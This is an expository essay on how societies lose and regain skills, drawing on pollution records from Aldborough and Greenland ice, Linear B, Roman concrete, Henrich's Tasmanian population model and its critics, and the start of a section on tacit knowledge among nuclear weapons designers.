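Loveluck and colleagues found that iron pollution fell only slightly in the early to mid-fifth century and then rose continuously until the mid-sixth. Lead pollution, already low under the late Empire, fell a little further until the mid-fifth century and then rose slightly for about a hundred years. Traces of bismuth, which coal smoke contains, suggest that smiths kept burning coal as their Roman predecessors had. Pollution from every metal then fell more sharply in the second half of the sixth century. The researchers are unsure why, but they suggest the cause was the bubonic plague that reached Europe in the 540s and the epidemics that followed. If they are right, disease damaged northern metalworking more than the end of Roman government had over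 a century earlier.

This conclusion depends on dates that are much less secure than the chemistry. The age model uses four radiocarbon dates and two from a method that measures when sand grains were last exposed to sunlight. A problematic radiocarbon result near the Roman levels widens the margin of error for everything before about 1100, and the researchers claim only to identify trends lasting several decades in that part of the core. The period from the mid-fourth century to the early or mid-sixth takes up about nine centimetres of mud, so an error of three centimetres would shift an event's date by roughly sixty years.

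They trust the early trends because the later ones match written records. For example, lead pollution drops around 1536, when Henry VIII's officials were dissolving the monasteries and salvaged roofing lead flooded the market. Iron drops sharply at about the time of the Black Death. These matches are encouraging, but Yorkshire had so many wars and epidemics that almost any dip could be matched to one.

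The chemical evidence that fifth-century workers were smelting new iron, and not mainly forging iron that already existed, is weaker than the headline result suggests. Arsenic typically rises and falls with iron at places where people smelt iron from ore, but here it does so only from the early sixth century. Before then it follows lead. In *Britain's economy did not collapse after the Romans left*, a press statement from the journal Antiquity, Loveluck says only that it is "possible" that metal production expanded steadily. The University of Cambridge was less careful and announced an economic boom.

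The written evidence would have misled historians more seriously, because people mined lead in the Dales for long periods without leaving a record of it. No inscription shows anyone mining lead there after the early third century, and Domesday Book, the survey of 1086, lists no mines there. Yet chemists have traced lead objects from around 800 to 850, found in York and Scandinavian ports, to the Dales and the northern Pennines.

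Loveluck and colleagues conclude that "islands" of metal-producing communities survived in a society that had lost much else. They present this as a rebuttal of Fleming's claim of total economic collapse, but the two accounts are largely compatible. Fleming writes mainly about the lowlands, where the Roman economy had been most developed, while Aldborough is on the edge of the uplands, close to its ores. One core cannot show how many such communities there were.

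### Lead in the Greenland ice

Wind also carried pollution as far as Greenland. Roman smelters heated lead ores to about 1,200 °C to extract the silver, and some of the lead they released fell there with the snow. In *Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice indicates European emissions tracked plagues, wars*, McConnell, Wilson and colleagues (2018) measured the lead in more than 400 metres of ice and estimated Europe's lead emissions from 1100 BC to AD 800.

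The dating is far more precise than at Aldborough. Sea salt, dust and sulphur in Greenland's snow vary with the seasons, so the researchers could count the years in the ice. They started from the layer left by a volcanic eruption in 1257, and checked their count against other volcanic layers and a timescale derived from tree rings. They estimate their dates are accurate to within a year or two. The ice provided about twelve distinct readings for each year of the Roman period.

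To convert the lead measurements into an estimate of output, McConnell and colleagues subtracted the natural lead from dust and volcanoes, then used a computer model of the atmosphere to calculate how much lead a smelter in southern Spain would have had to emit to leave the rest in Greenland. They had to assume that ancient winds resembled those of the twentieth century. The totals could be wrong by a factor of two, but the rises and falls are more reliable.

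Lead emissions were nearly four times as high during the long peace of the early Empire as in the last, war-torn decades of the Republic. They fell sharply when the Antonine plague, probably smallpox, broke out in 165, and fell further in the third century, during civil wars, invasions and a second great plague. Emissions from 235 to 284 were the lowest since about 900 BC. They were lower than in the late Republic, so they must have fallen by roughly three-quarters or more from their peak. They did not recover substantially until about 750, when people were mining at Melle in France and around Wirksworth in Derbyshire.

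The table compares the findings of McConnell and colleagues with those of Loveluck and colleagues. The Aldborough dates are approximate.

| Period | Lead in Greenland ice | Lead at Aldborough | Iron at Aldborough |
|---|---|---|---|
| c. 1–165 | Highest of antiquity | Not studied | Not studied |
| 235–284 | Lowest since about 900 BC | Not studied | Not studied |
| c. 350–450 | Low | Low, falling slightly | Slight fall in the early to mid-fifth century |
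| c. 450–550 | Low | Small rise | Continuous rise |
| c. 550–600 | Low | Sustained fall | Sharp fall |
| c. 750–850 | First major recovery, from about 750 | Peak from the late eighth century | Large increase in the ninth century |

European lead output had already been low for three centuries when the last western emperor lost his throne in 476. The large fall in mining therefore happened while the Roman state still existed, and plague is a more likely cause than political collapse. McConnell and colleagues think the disease killed miners, drove others away and reduced the demand for metal.

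The state also had little reason to maintain large silver mines once it no longer minted much silver. Emperors had paid their bills in a silver coin, the denarius, but by the later third century it contained less than 4 per cent silver. The government then relied mainly on gold and copper-alloy coins until the mid-fourth century.

This evidence does not show that people forgot how to smelt lead. In the fifth and sixth centuries, when very little lead was reaching Greenland, smelters near Aldborough were apparently still working on a small scale. The lead in the ice reflects the combined output of western Europe, which Spain dominated in Roman times, so a few small surviving workshops would hardly register.

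### Writing in Greece and Cyprus

Greece offers a clearer case of a skill that disappeared along with the palaces that employed the people who had it. From about 1400 BC, palace clerks on Crete and the Greek mainland kept accounts in a script called Linear B. It had about ninety signs, most of them for syllables, plus pictorial signs for goods such as wool and chariots. Nobody in modern times could read it until 1952, when the English architect Michael Ventris showed that the language was an early form of Greek.

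The Linear B tablets record flocks of sheep, rations for workers, bronze issued to smiths and offerings owed to gods. Archaeologists have found no letters, laws or poems in the script. Very few people seem to have used it; scholars who compared the handwriting at Pylos, a palace in south-western Greece, could distinguish only a few dozen writers. When fire destroyed the palaces around 1200 BC, the economy that these clerks had managed ended, and nobody had a reason to train new ones.

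Greeks began to write again in the eighth century BC, using an alphabet adapted from the Phoenicians, a trading people from the coast of modern Lebanon. They did not revive the old script, and probably did not know it had existed. They also used writing for new purposes. Some of the earliest surviving Greek inscriptions are owners' names and lines of verse on cups and jugs, which people could write without being employed by a palace.

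A real loss of writing is by far the most likely explanation for the gap. People had also painted Linear B on storage jars, and pottery lasts almost forever, yet there are no later examples on pots. The Greeks also later adopted a completely different script. The gap might still be partly an illusion, since the clerks wrote on unbaked clay, which survives only if a fire happens to bake it, and after the palaces burned there were no more archives for a fire to preserve. Later Greeks could also have written on leather or wood that has since rotted.

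Cyprus went through the same troubled period without losing writing. In the Late Bronze Age, Cypriots used a script called Cypro-Minoan, which scholars have not deciphered. They wrote it on small clay balls, pots and metal objects as well as tablets. A bronze roasting spit from about 1000 BC, found in a tomb near Paphos, bears a Greek man's name, Opheltas, in a related syllabic script. Cypriots continued to write Greek in this script until around the third century BC, long after other Greeks had adopted the alphabet.

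Writing may have survived in Cyprus because it had more uses there. The island exported copper throughout the eastern Mediterranean, and merchants or craftsmen who marked their goods would still have wanted to do so after a palace fell. Cyprus also suffered less destruction than mainland Greece, which may also have helped. Inscriptions from the two centuries after Opheltas are very scarce, however, so the script may have nearly died out there too.

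The same explanation fits the Hittite Empire, in what is now Turkey. Its clerks stopped writing cuneiform tablets when the state fell in the early twelfth century BC. The hieroglyphic script on its kings' monuments survived for another five centuries because the rulers of smaller successor kingdoms also wanted monuments.

### Roman concrete

Roman concrete is perhaps the most famous supposedly lost technology. It consisted of lumps of stone or brick in a mortar of lime and volcanic ash. Ordinary lime mortar hardens slowly by absorbing carbon dioxide from the air. Roman mortar could harden without air because the ash reacted with lime and water, so builders could use it in thick vaults and even under the sea. Whether the technology was lost depends on whether "lost" refers to the recipe, the supply of ash, or the demand for enormous buildings.

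Vitruvius, a Roman architect of the first century BC, wrote down much of the recipe, including the materials and their proportions, and scribes copied his work throughout the Middle Ages. But he may not have described everything that builders did. To make lime, workers heat limestone until it turns into *quicklime*, which reacts violently with water. Readers have usually understood Vitruvius to mean that builders first mixed the quicklime with water to make a paste, a process called slaking, and then added the ash.

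Seymour, Maragh and colleagues (2023), in *Hot mixing*, argue that Roman builders often put quicklime straight into the mortar instead. They examined mortar about 2,000 years old from the city wall of Privernum, near Rome, focusing on the white lumps of lime that are common in Roman concrete. Earlier researchers had often blamed such lumps on poor mixing or badly burned lime. Chemical maps showed that the lumps were porous and cracked, with a rim where the lime had reacted with the surrounding material. They think the quicklime heated up and expanded as it absorbed water, leaving lumps that had not fully dissolved.

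These lumps may help old concrete to repair itself. When a crack runs through a lump, water can dissolve some of its calcium and deposit it further along as calcite, which fills the gap. To test the idea, the researchers made modern concrete with and without quicklime, split the samples and fixed the halves half a millimetre apart. Water initially flowed through the cracks at 10 to 30 litres an hour. In the samples with quicklime, the flow fell to almost nothing within one to three weeks, while the sample without it kept leaking. Ordinary concrete can generally close only cracks up to about 0.2 millimetres wide by itself.

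The test shows that the mechanism can work in fresh concrete. It is weaker evidence about Roman buildings, because the samples contained modern Portland cement and new lime, whereas the lime in an old wall has mostly turned into carbonate and dissolves less readily. *Hot mixing* acknowledges this problem and suggests that the lumps' large surface area compensates for it. *Mineralized carbonates contribute to the millennial durability of Roman concrete*, a later study of concrete from a latrine at Hadrian's Villa, also attributes part of the material's long life to carbonates. Surviving Roman buildings are also a biased sample for comparison with modern concrete, because the bad ones fell down long ago.

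A building site in Pompeii provided more direct evidence of how the builders worked. The eruption of Vesuvius buried it in AD 79 with its tools, a half-built wall and heaps of material ready for use. In one heap, a team led by Admir Masic, who had also worked on the Privernum study, found intact pieces of quicklime already mixed dry with volcanic ash. Chemical analysis also distinguished this lime from slaked lime, according to MIT News' *Pompeii offers insights into ancient Roman building technology*. This is good evidence that these workmen used hot mixing, but Live Science cautions that it is hard to tell how widespread the method was. Masic has a commercial interest in the findings because he has started a company that uses lessons from Roman concrete in modern products.

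If the usual reading of Vitruvius is right, generations of architects had a respected manual that left out how at least some builders made the mortar. Masic suspects that readers have misunderstood the text, because Vitruvius mentions heat. Seymour and colleagues point out that he uses one Latin word for preparing structural lime (*extincta*) and another for plaster (*macerata*), and they suggest that the first could refer to hot mixing. A Roman apprentice could have learned the method by watching someone do it, without having to interpret the word. Hot mixing never vanished, as masons have also used it in other ancient mortars and in modern ones. Scholars mainly lost the knowledge that Romans had used it in concrete.

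Builders needed the ash as well as the recipe. The most prized ash came from around Pozzuoli, on the Bay of Naples, and the Romans shipped it across the empire, according to MIT News. *Early exploitation of Neapolitan pozzolan (pulvis puteolana) in the Roman theatre* (Dilaria, Secco and colleagues, 2023) identifies it in a theatre at Aquileia, at the northern end of the Adriatic. A builder there could know the recipe and still be unable to follow it once shipments stopped, which would be a production-base loss.

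There were substitutes, however. Romans also quarried volcanic material in the Euganean Hills of north-eastern Italy, according to *Discovery of a Roman Quarry for Pozzolanic aggregates in the Euganean Hills*. Builders without suitable ash could add crushed bricks or tiles to the lime. *Sustainable Mortars for Application in the Cultural Heritage Field* rates this mortar below the best ash mortar, but says high-strength Roman mortar remained in use until the Middle Ages. *Innovation through recycling in Iron Age plaster technology at Tell el-Burak, Lebanon* lists ceramics, slag and several other materials that can serve the same chemical function as the ash.

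Medieval builders evidently kept much of this knowledge. The builders of Hagia Sophia in Constantinople used mortar with crushed brick in the 530s, and masons later filled the walls of castles and cathedrals with rubble set in lime mortar. Eighth-century builders at Northampton had rotating machines for mixing mortar. But concrete construction on an imperial scale disappeared from western Europe. The Pantheon in Rome has a concrete dome 43 metres across, and harbours needed thousands of tons of ash. No western ruler in the seventh century could have paid for either, so masons had no chance to practise such work.

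### Who paid for the skill

In most of these cases, a skill's survival depended on who paid for it. The palaces were the only known employers of Linear B clerks, and the script disappeared when the palaces burned. Building large concrete vaults and mining silver at scale required a rich state, and both shrank or stopped when the state could no longer pay or no longer wanted the product. Greek fire, which only the Byzantine state made, is a similar case. Households, by contrast, kept farming, weaving and making pots by hand because they did this work for themselves. Ironworking near Aldborough and writing in Cyprus suggest that skills with many independent customers also had a good chance of surviving.

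The loss of the potter's wheel is hard to explain this way. Roman Britain's potters sold to farmers and townspeople as well as soldiers, so they did not serve a single institution, but their craft still vanished. Greek potters kept using the wheel after 1200 BC, although their states had collapsed at least as completely. By the tenth century BC they were making excellent wheel-thrown vases for communities that could not write.

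One possible reason is that British potters worked in large centres and sold over long distances, which required coins and safe roads. They had thousands of customers but depended on one government to reach them all. Greek potters may have sold mostly to people nearby. If so, the number of customers matters less than whether they can still buy after the state has gone. This is only a plausible explanation, since no potters' accounts survive from the fifth century.

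Lead smelting appears to be an exception to the theory that a skill disappears with the institution that organised it. The earliest dated ingots from the Dales carry official inscriptions from AD 81, and the Roman authorities evidently had a large part in the industry. If the theory were right, smelting should have ended by about 410. The Aldborough core suggests that it continued at a low level, which would have been possible if there were buyers other than the state. Loveluck and colleagues also mention Vireux, in the Ardennes, where an ironworking community lasted from the first century to the sixth and beyond.

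Fleming's list also contains exceptions. A household or village might do its own gardening and plank-making, yet by her account both largely disappeared. Perhaps the Roman versions depended on towns that bought vegetables and builders who ordered sawn timber. But the explanation is of little use if every awkward case can be reclassified this way. To test it, someone would have to list a society's skills and the customers for each before checking which skills survived. Demand is probably not the whole explanation anyway, since researchers have claimed similar losses in Tasmania, which had a very small population and no state to collapse.

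When these skills returned, somebody had usually begun paying for them again. The Church brought stone building back to Northumbria about 260 years after the end of Roman rule, and Aldborough's large output in the ninth century may mean that it had become a royal centre. Biscop and the Greeks of the eighth century BC could also turn to foreigners who still had the skills, Biscop to masons and glassmakers in Gaul and the Greeks to the Phoenicians, who had never stopped writing.

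## Models and experiments on how a skill disappears from a population

Some Pacific islanders lost useful skills although no state had collapsed around them and they still needed the things they had stopped making. In his 1912 paper "The Disappearance of Useful Arts", the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers described how people on scattered islands of Oceania had given up pottery, the bow and arrow, and even canoes. The ancestors of the Torres Islanders, in the far north of what is now Vanuatu, must have arrived in seaworthy boats. When Rivers worked in the region, the islanders had only crude bamboo catamarans, which were useless for fishing and too flimsy to leave the island group. Their neighbours in the Banks Islands had lost canoe-making for a time and were slowly relearning it in the mid-nineteenth century.

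Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, retells these cases and notes that the islands without canoes all had the raw materials for them. He admits that Rivers's evidence is too thin to favour any one explanation. He suggests that a group can be too small to keep a difficult skill, because each generation copies the last one imperfectly and a small group produces too few exceptional pupils to make up for the errors. He built a mathematical model of this process to explain a more famous case, the Aboriginal people of Tasmania.

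### The Tasmanian record

People first walked to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, when a land bridge joined it to mainland Australia. Rising seas flooded the bridge between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and the Tasmanians then lived in isolation until European explorers arrived. They numbered about 4,000 by then, according to the estimate Henrich uses, and their toolkit had only about two dozen items. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes.

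Excavated bone tools are better evidence of a lost skill than a short list of tools, since the Tasmanians may never have had some of the items missing from the list. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers about 7,000 years old, but only one for every fifteen in layers about 4,000 years old. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago. People had probably used some of them to make warm clothing. Despite the cool, wet climate, the Tasmanians whom Europeans met wore wallaby skins over their shoulders and rubbed grease or ochre on the rest of their bodies.

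The evidence about fishing is disputed. Fish bones are common in layers from 8,000 to 5,000 years ago but had vanished across Tasmania by 3,800 years ago. Europeans later reported that Tasmanians were disgusted by the idea of eating fish. But the archaeologist Everett Bassett has argued that the early bones came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered. If so, Tasmanians may have had no fishing skills to lose. Henrich asks why, in that case, seal bones continue through the later layers when fish bones do not.

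Tasmanian stone tools improved slightly over the same millennia, so the losses did not affect every craft. Rhys Jones, the archaeologist who did much of the early work, wrote of a "slow strangulation of the mind". Henrich rejects that idea and assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities. He looks for the cause in the number of people who could learn from one another.

He also considers whether Tasmania's climate made the missing tools unnecessary, and compares the island with Tierra del Fuego, a colder place at the southern tip of South America. The foragers there had bows, harpoons, fishing nets, sewn clothing and bark canoes with paddles. There were at least twice as many of them as Tasmanians, and they kept in contact with larger groups to the north. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off the warm north coast of Australia, had little outside contact. In a comparison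 of 23 foraging groups, the Tiwi and the Tasmanians tied for the simplest food-getting tools. This suggests that isolation matters, but two groups are too few to establish it.

### Henrich's model

Suppose N people practise a craft such as net-making, each with some level of skill. Everyone in the next generation tries to copy the best net-maker. Most do worse than he did, because they misunderstand or forget some of what they see. A few do better, through luck or a successful experiment.

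The quantity α is how far a learner typically falls short of the person he copies, and β is how widely learners' results vary. Henrich assumes that the results follow a *Gumbel distribution*, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, which statisticians often use for extreme values such as each year's highest flood. Its average lies 0.577β above its peak.

In a group with this distribution, the best of N people is on average β ln N more skilled than the average person, where ln is the natural logarithm. Copying the best person therefore gives the next generation a head start of β ln N over the old average. The most common result is to end up α below the best person. Because a few learners do much better than that, the average learner ends up only α − 0.577β below. Subtracting this loss from the head start gives the change in average skill from one generation to the next:

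change = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The skill holds steady when the change is zero, which happens at

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The skill improves if there are more than N* learners and decays if there are fewer. A skill with α/β = 7 needs about 616 learners, and a harder one with α/β = 9 needs about 4,550. Each increase of one in the ratio multiplies the required number by about 2.7, so a moderately harder skill needs a much larger population to sustain it.

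The numbers are so large because learners rarely surpass their teacher, the best person of the previous generation. Under these assumptions, about one in 1,100 does when α/β is 7, and about one in 8,100 does when it is 9.

The table gives the change in average skill per generation, in units of β, as the number of learners repeatedly halves.

| Learners | Easier skill (α/β = 7) | Harder skill (α/β = 9) |
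|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | +2.56 | +0.56 |
| 4,000 | +1.87 | −0.13 |
| 2,000 | +1.18 | −0.82 |
| 1,000 | +0.48 | −1.52 |
| 500 | −0.21 | −2.21 |

Halving the number of learners lowers the change in skill by 0.69β, whether the group starts with 8,000 people or 1,000. The consequences for a skill depend on how close the group already was to the minimum that skill requires. After a drop from 8,000 to 4,000, the easier skill keeps improving, but the harder one begins a slow decline.

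Henrich estimates that Tasmania had 800 to 1,000 learners for any one craft. He halves the population of 4,000 because men and women did different work, then leaves out children and, for the lower figure, older people. In a group of that size, the easier skill in the table would keep improving while the harder one decayed. He uses this difference to explain why stone tools improved as other crafts disappeared. Before the sea rose, the Tasmanians had belonged to a larger network that reached into southern Australia.

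The model could also explain why lost skills did not come back. Clever individuals may have reinvented bone awls or fish traps many times, but their pupils would have copied the skill badly, and it would have faded within a few generations. Henrich thinks this is an advantage over the theory of *cultural drift*, in which small groups lose skills by chance, for example because the only people who know a skill die young. Under drift, easy skills should disappear as well as hard ones, and nothing would prevent people from reinventing them.

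In the equation, the rate of change does not depend on the level of skill, so a group below the minimum would keep getting worse at the same rate indefinitely. Henrich supposes that the decline eventually stops because people switch to simpler tools, which they can copy well enough to maintain. This is plausible, but it is not part of the equation.

### Experiments with nets, knots and paper planes

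Psychologists can vary how many people a volunteer can learn from, whereas archaeologists cannot change the size of a past population. Two early experiments favoured Henrich's view. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues asked volunteers to make arrowheads and fishing nets on a computer, and members of larger groups made better ones. In 2014 Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues, Henrich among them, had volunteers learn knot-tying and image editing from earlier participants. Those with access to more teachers preserved difficult skills better.

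*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) points out that both experiments made it easy to find the best teacher. Derex's volunteers saw everyone's scores and then chose one person's work to look at. Muthukrishna's volunteers also saw scores and could study up to five people's work, but they mostly concentrated on the most successful. These conditions are close to Henrich's assumption that everybody identifies and copies the best person. The experiments therefore show that his mechanism can work where that assumption holds, but not whether the assumption holds outside the laboratory.

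Fay and colleagues made the choice harder. They asked 543 students at the University of Western Australia to fold a sheet of paper into a plane that would fly as far as possible. Most of the students belonged to chains of eight generations. Each person studied one, two or four planes from the previous generation and saw how far each had flown. They had a minute and a half with each plane and could not skip the bad ones. They then had five minutes to build a plane for the next generation to study. Another 31 students worked alone and built eight planes each.

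| Condition | Chains | Students | Change in flight distance from first to eighth plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 31 | 31 | +1.38 m |
| One plane to study | 16 | 128 | +1.21 m |
| Two planes to study | 8 | 128 | +0.22 m |
| Four planes to study | 8 | 256 | −0.23 m |

The changes with two and four planes were too small to distinguish from chance. The larger groups had better planes to copy, since the best of four first-generation planes usually flew further than a single one. Students in every condition tended to imitate the planes that flew furthest, but those who had seen more planes copied them less exactly. Fay and colleagues suspect that four designs were too many to hold in mind at once. They also found that planes in the larger groups had more folds, which may have made them harder to copy.

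This is good evidence that more teachers can be worse than one when a learner must divide his attention among them. It is weaker evidence against Henrich, because paper planes are probably too easy. In his model, a chain with one person per generation should get steadily worse unless α is less than 0.577β, which means copying a plane involves almost no loss. The one-plane chains improved, and so did the people working alone. Henrich accepts that people can improve very simple skills alone, and he does not expect small groups to lose them. A fairer test would use a task that took months to learn and that hardly anyone could work out alone, but few students would volunteer for it.

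Laboratory groups are also tiny. Comparing one teacher with four is weak evidence about the difference between 1,000 practitioners and 4,000, most of whom a learner would never meet.

### Whether learners copy the best

*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) objects that people in small societies mostly do not learn from the best person available. Studies of foragers and small-scale farmers suggest that children learn mainly from their parents, and may later refine their skills by watching other relatives, copying whatever most people do, or practising. Simulating these other ways of learning often changed the effect of population size. A larger population is no better at keeping its skills if everyone copies a parent or the majority, and size matters only within a certain range if learners choose teachers at random.

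Henrich had already answered part of this objection in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (2006), a reply to the anthropologist Dwight Read. He agrees that nobody can find the best net-maker on an island of 67,800 square kilometres. But he calls the assumption that they can conservative, because it makes skills easier for the population to keep. If learners can find only the best person in their own band, they choose from a smaller pool and skills should decay even sooner.

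He had also extended the model to parents. If a proportion p of learners copy the best person and the rest copy a parent, the change in average skill becomes

change = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

The skill then changes more slowly, but the minimum number of learners stays the same as long as p is above zero. This result assumes that children on average match their parents' skill, because otherwise p would not multiply the whole expression. If children fell short of their parents too, every child who learned at home would pull the average down, and the number of learners needed to prevent decay would rise steeply.

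Henrich and his critics are partly answering different questions. Henrich asks whether more realistic learning would make skills less likely to disappear, and he is probably right that it would not. Vaesen and colleagues ask whether population size explains which skills survive. If learners cannot find the experts, a hard skill may decay in a large population as well as in a small one, and Tasmania's isolation would then explain little of its loss of skills.

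Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that people would respond to a loss of skill by giving up the tool. They imagine a community that catches 100 fish a day with nets until a disease kills some of its best fishers, after which it catches 90. In Henrich's account, the community would switch to a simpler method, such as hand lines. But it could instead practise more, trade for food, or accept the smaller catch, which might be enough with fewer people to feed.

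### Whether a larger group helps with intricate skills

In Henrich's model, a complex skill is one that is hard to copy. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, used the economist Herbert Simon's definition instead, in which complexity depends on how strongly the parts of a thing affect each other. By this definition, a bow is more complex than a necklace of a hundred beads, because the thickness of its wood, the length of its string and the weight of the arrow all have to suit one another, while a badly made bead doesn't affect the others.

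Querbes and colleagues simulated a skill as a row of elements, each of which a person does in one of two ways. Each element's value depends on how it is done and, in more complex skills, on how some of the other elements are done. Learners choose a teacher and copy each element with a small chance of error. After 100 generations, the researchers compared groups of 10 people with groups of 500.

The large groups usually did better when the elements had little effect on each other. This advantage disappeared as the connections between elements grew denser, and with enough connections, even groups of 10,000 people did no better than groups of 10.

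One reason is copying errors. If a skill has 50 elements and a learner has a 1 per cent chance of copying each one wrongly, the chance of at least one mistake is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395). In a densely connected skill, one mistake changes the value of many other elements, so a pupil can end up with a much worse version of an excellent technique. The other reason is that experts become harder to recognise. Learners in these simulations were more likely to choose good teachers than bad ones, but the best person stood out less when the skill was densely connected. When Querbes and colleagues let every learner identify the best person, large groups kept most of their advantage.

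The simulation suggests that numbers alone cannot protect intricate skills, in small groups or large ones, and that accurate copying matters more. Nobody knows whether Tasmanian crafts resembled the necklace or the bow in this respect, so the simulation cannot be used to determine what happened in Tasmania.

### What the Tasmanians gave up

The archaeological argument depends on whether the abandoned skills were harder than the ones Tasmanians kept. Vaesen and colleagues, who include the Tasmania specialist Richard Cosgrove, accept only the loss of bone points as certain. These were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end against a rough surface. Tasmanians who no longer made them still wove baskets, mined ochre, built waterproof shelters and strung necklaces of pierced shells. They also learned long songs and dances, which may well have been more complex than a sharpened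 bone by Henrich's own definition.

Henrich's most detailed example of a difficult bone tool is an arrow that took fourteen steps and seven different tools to make, but it comes from Tierra del Fuego, not Tasmania. The two sides even disagree about Tasmanian boats. Vaesen and colleagues list seaworthy bark canoes among the skills that survived, whereas Henrich describes crude rafts that women sometimes had to pull while swimming in cold water.

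Read (2006), in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, argues that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for their needs. He thinks people consider how long a skill takes to learn. They are more likely, in his view, to drop a skill because they have changed how they get food or found another technique than because they lack experts to copy. Henrich's comparison with Tierra del Fuego is a reasonable reply to the claim that people on a cold coast don't need nets or warm clothes. It is a weaker reply to the more modest claim that the Tasmanians got by well enough without bone points.

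Read also doubted that the scattered Tasmanian bands formed a single pool of learners. Henrich has fairly strong evidence that they did. Hunting with dogs spread quickly across the island, and people along the western and northern coasts used a fine stone from a quarry far from many of their camps. If ideas travelled as easily as the stone did, the island had roughly the 800 to 1,000 learners Henrich assumes.

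The timing fits the model less well. The land bridge flooded at least 10,000 years ago, but bone tools lasted until about 3,500 years ago, some 260 generations later. The model allows for such a long delay if the number of learners fell only just below the minimum, because the decline would then be very slow. But many other things could also have changed over that period. The loss of bone tools was real, but the evidence that a small population caused it is weak.

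### Counting tools in other societies

Anthropologists have also tested the idea without Tasmania, by checking whether larger societies have more complicated tools. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, compared 40 farming and herding groups from five regions of the world. They counted every kind of tool that each group used to produce food, and the number of distinct parts in those tools. (A stone for throwing has one part, while an arrow with a separate shaft, head and feathers has several.)

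Larger groups had more tools, and their tools had more parts in total. With all three measures on a logarithmic scale, population size accounted for about 27 per cent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 per cent of the variation in the number of parts. The relationship remained after the researchers took into account rainfall and temperature, which they used as rough measures of the risk of food shortages. An earlier study by Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found a similar pattern in the fishing gear of ten societies in Oceania.

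An earlier comparison of 20 hunter-gatherer groups, also led by Collard, had found that climate predicted their tools but population did not. Collard and colleagues suggest that hunter-gatherers may share knowledge more freely, which would make up for their small numbers. Another possibility is that population matters only above a certain size. The largest hunter-gatherer group in the sample had about 12,000 people, and many of the farming groups were much larger. A threshold would fit badly with Henrich's equation, in which halving the number of learners does as much harm in a large group as in a small one.

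Three years later, Collard joined Vaesen and others in attacking the population theory. They counted eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, and only the two on farmers, herders and fishers supported the theory. They also gave a new reason to doubt those two. Larger societies tend to have more specialists, such as smiths and carpenters, and a person who makes one thing all day can learn to make more complicated ones. Specialisation could therefore produce the same correlation even if small societies had no shortage of gifted pupils. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since better farming tools can feed more people.

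On this evidence, a small population probably makes it harder for some societies to maintain a varied toolkit, but it leads to loss less reliably than Henrich's equation suggests.

### Practitioners rather than inhabitants

Nearly every adult in Tasmania practised the common crafts, so the number of people learning a craft was close to the number of adults of the sex that practised it. In a society with specialists, the number of learners can be thousands of times smaller than the population. Suppose that a skill with α/β = 7 has 700 practitioners in a country of ten million. If 100 of them leave without successors, the remaining 600 are fewer than the minimum of 616, even though the country's population has barely changed. The same skill would be safer on an island of 2,000 adults who all practised it.

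*Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* (2023) presents a model in which dividing a population into specialised guilds may let it develop a more complex culture but makes it more likely to lose parts of that culture. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (2022) finds that the effective population, which is the number that matters, can be far smaller than a head count of practitioners when many people learn from the same few teachers. A hundred engineers who all trained under one professor share his mistakes and provide much less variety than a hundred who trained separately.

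Contact with other groups helps preserve a skill. In Henrich's model, the population includes everyone who regularly learns from one another, whichever group they belong to. Twenty glassmakers who exchange apprentices with 500 abroad are part of a pool of 520, and they may lose some of their skill if a war or an embargo closes the border.

Post-Roman Britain had far more inhabitants than Tasmania, yet it lost the potter's wheel, probably because its potters had lost their customers. Henrich's model takes the number of learners, N, as given, but where people learn a trade to earn a living, N depends on how many of them others are willing to pay.

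Writing and formal training change the other terms. Drawings, manuals and surviving examples make a skill easier to copy, which reduces α, though they help less with its tacit parts. Examinations and published results help learners find good teachers. If a manual reduced α/β from 9 to 7, the minimum would fall from about 4,550 practitioners to 616. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured α and β for any real craft. Henrich hoped that archaeologists who make ancient tools for research would estimate them.

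For a well-documented skill with only a handful of experts, bad luck may be a greater danger than poor copying. Suppose that each expert has an even chance of training a successor before retiring. With 20 experts, the chance that none does is about one in a million. With five it is about 3 per cent, and with two it is 25 per cent. These figures assume that the experts' chances are independent. If all 20 work for one employer, who closes the workshop and stops taking apprentices, the skill could disappear within a generation.

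## Recent losses recorded in documents and interviews: warheads, rocket engines and Soviet laboratories

Nearly everyone in the United States who knows how to design a nuclear warhead works, or once worked, for laboratories that the federal government owns. The government stopped ordering new designs when the Cold War ended, and no other customer could lawfully take its place. The rocket engines that lifted Americans towards the Moon also had a single buyer, as did most Soviet laboratories. All these buyers stopped or sharply cut their orders within living memory. Many of the files survive, and researchers could interview people who had done the work. Archaeologists studying Roman Britain have no such testimony about whether potters forgot how to use the wheel or only lost their customers.

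This evidence has weaknesses of its own. Weapons work is secret, and people who call a skill fragile often want money to preserve it.

### What weapons designers could not write down

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) examines whether the world could forget how to make a nuclear bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi, of the University of Edinburgh, interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, New Mexico, and Livermore, California, to learn how designers worked and what kind of knowledge they used. According to a later version of the study, in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, they sought no security clearance and did not ask about the features of particular weapons.

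The laboratories had some of the fastest computers in the world, and a single program for modelling a nuclear explosion could run to a million lines. But the designers said these programs did not contain everything they knew. One told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the programs explained 95 per cent of the physics at best, and sometimes only half. Staff considered a prediction "pretty good" if the energy of the actual explosion came within 25 per cent of it.

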